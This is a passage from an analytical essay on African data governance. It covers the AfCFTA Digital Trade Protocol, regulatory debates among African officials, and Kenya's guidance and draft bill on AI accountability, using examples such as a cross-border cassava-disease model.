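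GIZ reports that Mozambique's draft aims for safer data sharing, clearer roles for institutions and more public benefit from data. A government could achieve all three without letting any data leave the country, so the draft is weak evidence of progress on the cross-border half of the Framework. GIZ also has an interest in reporting success, because it supported both the drafting of the Framework and its domestication. The Abuja participants had warned that donors' projects can draw money and attention away from national priorities. Mozambique's actions after the outside support ends will be better evidence of progress than the workshop.

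### How much regulation

African officials and companies disagree about whether the continent needs more data law. Several of them argued about it in June 2025 at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Norway. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* (2025) transcribes the session.

Bitange Ndemo, Kenya's ambassador to the European Union, wanted to abandon the Malabo Convention, which is separate from the Framework. He argued that Africans had regulated data before they knew what it could do for them, and that nobody was implementing the treaty anyway. He preferred to show people the benefits first and regulate afterwards.

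This order is a problem because people can be harmed before they benefit from data. Experian's customers needed protection in 2020 whether or not they had benefited yet. Dropping the treaty would also leave in place the national laws that firms have to comply with. Africa would have just as many rules and one fewer common standard, which is the opposite of what Hlomani and Ncube want.

Kojo Boakye, Meta's vice president for public policy in Africa, praised the Framework as a chance to harmonise national laws. He warned against copying Europe, citing Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, and said that some governments treat enforcement partly as a source of revenue. Meta had its own reasons to care about fines, since a Nigerian tribunal had upheld one of $220 million against it two months earlier. Harmonisation may still be a good idea, because start-ups, unlike Meta, can't afford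 lawyers in every African capital.

Salima Bah, Sierra Leone's communications minister, answered the point about revenue by saying that a small country may adopt the most draconian rule it can because it often has no other way to get a large technology company to negotiate. In her view, African governments lean towards the GDPR because Europe seems to have brought the companies under some control. Weak bargaining power explains harsh national rules better than a mistaken belief about server security does. It also suggests that small states would have less need of such rules if they could negotiate together.

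An audience member who worked on the African Union's implementation effort made the related complaint that technology companies like to appear at international forums but tend to stay away when a country is writing its policy. Boakye replied that Meta wanted to be involved.

Wakabi Wairagala of CIPESA thought harmonisation could start in the regional blocs, and said his organisation was working with GIZ on a common data governance law for the East African Community. Since those countries already share an economic community, they would gain more from common rules than fifty-odd states that trade little with each other. The risk is that each bloc will write a different law, as several did before the Malabo Convention.

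### The trade protocol

Unlike the Framework, the AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol is a treaty that can bind governments. African Union leaders adopted it in February 2024 and its annexes, including one on cross-border data transfers, a year later. In the law thesis *Cross-Border Data Flows and Digital Trade Integration in Africa*, Abdulquadir (2026) reads the protocol and the data-transfer annex together as a general duty to allow data transfers for digital trade, subject to the treaty's conditions and exceptions. The protocol also restricts governments' power to make firms from other member states use local servers as a condition of doing business.

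A state may depart from these duties for a legitimate public policy objective or to protect its essential security. In doing so, it may not discriminate arbitrarily, disguise protectionism as policy or restrict transfers more than the objective requires. This resembles the European test, but Europe accepts only public security as a reason for localising non-personal data. "Public policy" could cover privacy, tax collection, policing and much else, so the breadth of the exception will depend largely on how strictly anyone examines a state's claim.

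The protocol takes effect only after 22 states have ratified it, and then only for those states. The main AfCFTA agreement reached 22 ratifications in just over a year, far faster than the Malabo Convention reached the fifteen it needed. The protocol's annexes are so recent that it probably still has fewer than 22. Until it has 22, its data transfer duties bind no state, which leaves it in much the same legal position as the Framework.

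If the protocol does take effect, many national laws may need less change than one might expect. Abdulquadir compares Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa and concludes that their rules differ mainly in institutional capacity, regulatory method and the order in which governments implement them, and that deep legal conflicts are rarer. On this view, the protocol requires compatible laws, not identical ones, so a country with a sound statute but an understaffed regulator needs money more than a new statute.

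Nigeria's hosting rule for telecom subscribers' data looks harder to defend, because a rule meant to develop local industry is hard to tell from disguised protectionism. Rwanda's requirement to store personal data at home would also need a justification. Both governments could argue that their police need quick access to the records, but they would then have to explain why an agreement with the state where the data is held wouldn't provide it.

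In 2022 the African Union itself doubted that trade agreements alone were the right instruments for governing cross-border data. One reason for doubt is that the protocol covers data that moves for digital trade, so a Kenyan hospital sending patient records to Ghana for research might get no help from it. It also doesn't require ministries to publish their data in a usable format. Enforcement is also difficult because only states can bring cases under the AfCFTA's dispute rules. A Ghanaian start-up that wanted to challenge Nigeria's hosting rule would first have to persuade its own government to sue a much larger one, and African governments have seldom sued each other over trade.

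## How data rules affect AI development and accountability in Africa

Hlomani's direct statements on AI are mostly about power. In their February 2024 essay, Timcke and Hlomani argue that companies and governments outside Africa largely decide which AI systems Africans live with, and that some of them market surveillance tools that undermine human rights. They did not yet consider AI a primary threat to African democracy, but they thought it could soon become one and wanted governments to regulate it while it was new. In their longer report, they recommend that African states coordinate their rules, and that technical audits be paired with analysis of the political, social and economic causes of AI's injustices.

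The study with Ncube discusses AI much less, and treats it mainly as a source of non-personal data, alongside connected sensors. That is only partly right, because AI also produces personal data, such as the score a bank's credit model gives a named customer. Neither the study nor the essay argues that freer data flows would help African AI developers. That argument is an inference from Hlomani's work on data, and one of the main objections to it comes from his work on AI.

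### From stored records to a trained model

In his slides on the Framework, Hlomani starts from the claim that data has very little value by itself. It becomes valuable when somebody wants it, infrastructure exists to store and share cleaned data, and people have the skills to turn it into a product or a decision. A ministry gets almost nothing from owning thirty years of paper rainfall records that nobody asks for.

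The slides also describe data as a public good. Economists use that term for something that many people can use at once and that nobody can be kept from using. Data meets the first condition but often fails the second, because whoever holds it can refuse to share it.

Both points matter for AI because a developer usually has to combine records from several holders. Suppose a company in Kampala wants to build a model that recognises cassava disease from photographs of leaves, and that Uganda has 6,000 labelled photographs, Kenya 5,000 and Tanzania 9,000. If one strain of a virus appears almost only in the Tanzanian set, a model trained on Ugandan photographs alone would probably miss that strain if it spread to Uganda.

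To combine the three sets, the company needs permission to take the photographs out of Kenya and Tanzania and to train a model on records that farm advisers collected for another purpose. Each label has to mean the same disease in all three countries, and the ministries have to hand over the files. Transfer law covers only taking the photographs out of the two countries. If the files include farmers' phone numbers or the coordinates of their farms, the files are also personal data. The company could delete those details, but without the coordinates it couldn't see where an outbreak is heading.

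Federated learning may make it unnecessary to move the photographs. Each ministry trains the model on its own server and sends out only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This slightly weakens the case for letting data cross borders freely. But many ministries lack the suitable server and skilled staff that federated learning requires, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training records from a model's parameters.

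### Who gains from open data

A large American company could use the same 20,000 photographs, and it has far more computing power than the company in Kampala. If Timcke and Hlomani are right that outsiders already shape most AI in Africa, opening the data could strengthen the outsiders further.

The farmers may not mind who trained a model if it is cheap and works on their cassava. Local industry would lose out, and the farmers might too if the foreign company later becomes the only supplier and raises its price. Computing power is also less of a barrier than it first appears, because a small firm can adapt a freely downloadable model with a modest number of local examples, which takes much less computing than training one from scratch. Local data is then the scarce resource, and rules that keep it in separate countries hurt the small firm most.

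Localisation doesn't solve the problem either, because neither a ban on transfers nor a right to transfer gives developers access to data. If MTN keeps its Rwandan customers' records in Kigali, MTN still controls them, and a Rwandan developer has no more right to use them than when they were in Uganda.

Hlomani's institute, Research ICT Africa, has worked on this problem for social media data. For *Towards an African alliance for meaningful data access*, its researchers interviewed 36 experts and practitioners from around sub-Saharan Africa. They found demand for platform data, but also weak data skills and little public awareness of why the data matters. The report calls for an alliance to press for access. Hendrix (2024), in *Can An Alliance Get Access to Platform Data for African Researchers?*, explains why Europe's progress could make Africa's position worse. The EU's Digital Services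 Act requires platforms to give vetted researchers access to data, so African scholars may need European partners to study their own countries.

The institute's executive director, Alison Gillwald, told Hendrix that Africans need this data to develop their own systems as well as for research. Neither account names Hlomani, so it is safer to credit the institute. The group behind the campaign invited X, Meta, Google and TikTok to a discussion in Cape Town, but none of them came.

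Sharing data on conditions is probably a better policy for AI than either banning data exports or leaving them unrestricted. A ministry could give its leaf photographs to African researchers for free and ask a large company for something in return, such as letting farmers use the finished model for free. These conditions would be hard to enforce, because a ministry can't easily tell which photographs were used to train a model abroad.

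### Kenya's guidance on AI

For accountability, Hlomani and Ncube propose data protection authorities that can investigate breaches across borders, mutual assistance agreements between states, and open, consultative rule-making. They had leaks and cybercrime in mind. It usually isn't a crime for a loan model to treat applicants unfairly, so the agreements would have to cover ordinary regulatory cases to be of much use against harms from AI.

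Kenya is a good test of how far a data protection authority can go. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the country's 2019 Data Protection Act to AI systems, from their design to their deletion. Its status is unclear. PPC Land's *Kenya forces impact assessments on recommendation engines and 7 other AI uses* describes the July text as a draft without a start date, but allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the outgoing commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, spoke in November of guidance her office had issued. Much of the text restates duties that the Act already imposes, so the uncertainty matters less.

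The strongest part concerns automated decisions. The Act gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if a machine alone made it. In one of the Office's invented examples, an insurer uses a model to decline claims that look fraudulent. The insurer must tell the claimant that the decision was automated, explain the main factors, and have the claim examined afresh by a qualified person with the authority to reverse the decision. These requirements are more specific than anything Hlomani and Ncube propose.

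The Act makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that another law authorises or that the person has consented to. Lenders can often rely on the contract exception, so they may well automate the initial decision and have a person review the case only if the applicant asks. Review on request will help applicants who know their rights more than those who assume that a refusal is final.

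The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner also treats an AI system's conclusions about an identifiable person as personal data. A Kenyan can therefore ask to see a risk score and have it corrected. But if a developer can't remove someone's data from a trained model, it may record why and take other measures instead of erasing it.

The rules on training data are strict, and they apply to local firms as well as foreign ones. A public hospital may not give patient records to a company building a commercial diagnostic tool without further assessment and legal authority, because it collected the records to treat patients. Personal data also does not become lawful training material just because it is publicly accessible. Patients have the same interest in their records whether the company using them is Kenyan or foreign, even if a Nairobi start-up could reasonably complain that it must follow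 rules its foreign competitors escaped when they trained their models on scraped data years ago.

### When the model or the offender is out of reach

Many Kenyan firms use AI models that run abroad. Mwanaspoti's *Regulator now plans tighter data shields on offshore AI platforms* links the draft guidance to the growing use of such tools by banks, insurers and other firms. Under the guidance, a bank has to meet Kenya's ordinary data transfer rules and sign an agreement that limits the vendor to the bank's instructions. A vendor that suffers a breach has 48 hours to tell the bank. If the breach is likely to put people at risk, the bank must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it.

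Most of this depends on the contract, and a Kenyan bank has little power to change a global cloud company's standard terms. Kassait made a similar point about countries, calling negotiations with multinational companies "lopsided" when a country relies on other people's infrastructure. She also told Capital FM, in a report carried by allAfrica, that she was leaving Kenya's ratification of the Malabo Convention unfinished, along with legal reforms to let her office pursue cross-border cases through mutual legal assistance. After six years, one of the continent's more active regulators still lacked what Hlomani and Ncube had asked for. This supports their proposal and suggests that a competent authority can't provide cross-border enforcement by itself.

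Holding governments accountable is also difficult. Timcke and Hlomani report that Uganda has used facial recognition to monitor and suppress political opponents. Kenya's guidance prohibits real-time biometric surveillance unless a law specifically authorises it, but a government with a majority in parliament can pass such a law. Kassait said that public bodies were subject to scrutiny too, citing recommendations her office had made to them, but a recommendation is unlikely to stop a security service.

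### Harm from data that identifies nobody

The guidance covers only personal data. Suppose an insurer trains a model on satellite images and rainfall readings, and based on its output stops selling crop insurance in one district. Every farmer there loses the chance of cover, possibly because of a mistake in the model. None of them can demand an explanation or a human review, because the insurer processed no data about them.

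This gap is only partial, because if a model processes personal data, the developer has to test it for discriminatory results and compare its accuracy across demographic groups. But rules of this kind apply only when there is personal data somewhere in the system.

Hlomani and Ncube's approach would leave the gap open, since they want non-personal data to face less scrutiny. They are right that the rainfall readings harm nobody by crossing a border, but harm comes from how the insurer uses them. A state could let the readings move freely and still require the insurer to justify its decision. To do so, it would need a law about how organisations use AI, because a law about kinds of data wouldn't cover that decision.

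Kenya is considering such a law. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would create an independent AI commissioner and place heavier duties on high-risk systems. Whether the bill would help the farmers depends on whether crop insurance counts as high-risk. Banks would also have one more authority to answer to. Gichana's *A Deep-Dive of the Draft Data Governance Policy, 2026* (2026) explains that a separate draft national data governance policy also covers non-personal data, though much of the attention is on that data's economic value.

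A farmers' group could raise a case like this in the consultation that Hlomani and Ncube call for. Kenya did consult on a third document, a draft policy on AI and other emerging technologies. According to PPC Land, the consultation opened on 21 July 2026 with a deadline of 4 August. Two weeks is enough time for a technology company's lawyers to respond, but not for a cooperative that has to hear about the draft and then agree on a reply.

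### Rights for individuals and power for groups

Other African researchers disagree about how much data protection law can do here. Chinasa Okolo's position, the closest to Hlomani and Ncube's, is set out in *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* (2024), which treats stronger data protection laws and better enforcement as groundwork for governing AI. Its advantage is that most African countries already have a law to build on, but it doesn't help the farmers in the insurance example.

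Jake Effoduh, Ugochukwu Akpudo and Jude Kong (2024) go further in *Toward a trustworthy and inclusive data governance policy for the use of artificial intelligence in Africa*. They want states to question how much, if at all, particular public services should rely on AI, and to buy foreign systems through a transparent process when no local option exists. A government has more leverage as a buyer than a bank does. A health ministry that buys for a whole country can make explanations and bias tests a condition of the sale, even if the country's regulator could never inspect the vendor's offices.

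Pollicy, a feminist technology organisation in Uganda, proposes collective bargaining over data. One farmer's leaf photographs are worth almost nothing to a developer, but a cooperative with 20,000 members has a collection it can sell or withhold. The cooperative can also object to a use of the data that identifies none of its members, which an individual privacy right doesn't allow. *Democratic AI governance*, an article on what Africa can learn from the EU's AI Act, similarly criticises the Act for doing too little for public participation and deliberation, although the Act adds individual rights to an explanation and to lodge a complaint.

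Collective bargaining is harder over data than over wages. A strike deprives an employer of labour, but a developer refused by one cooperative can buy cassava photographs from another, and the resulting model will also work on the first cooperative's crop. The bargaining group therefore has to be very large, perhaps a regional bloc. Effoduh and colleagues' procurement rules look more practical for a dataset that already has many sellers. Pollicy's idea suits data that only one community can supply, such as recordings of a language with few speakers.

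### The Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Like the Framework, the strategy is not binding. Its recommendations on data build on the Framework and call for governments to make more high-quality, diverse datasets available for AI. This adds a purpose to the Framework's rules on sharing, because a ministry could first publish the records that local developers need.

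The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up institutions, writing national strategies, training people and raising money. The core projects start only in 2028. Kenya's bill and draft policies are the kind of national work planned for the first phase, although Kenya had its own reasons for producing them. The strategy has not removed the obstacles to combining data across borders, so the company in Kampala would still have to negotiate separately with the Kenyan and Tanzanian ministries for its photographs.
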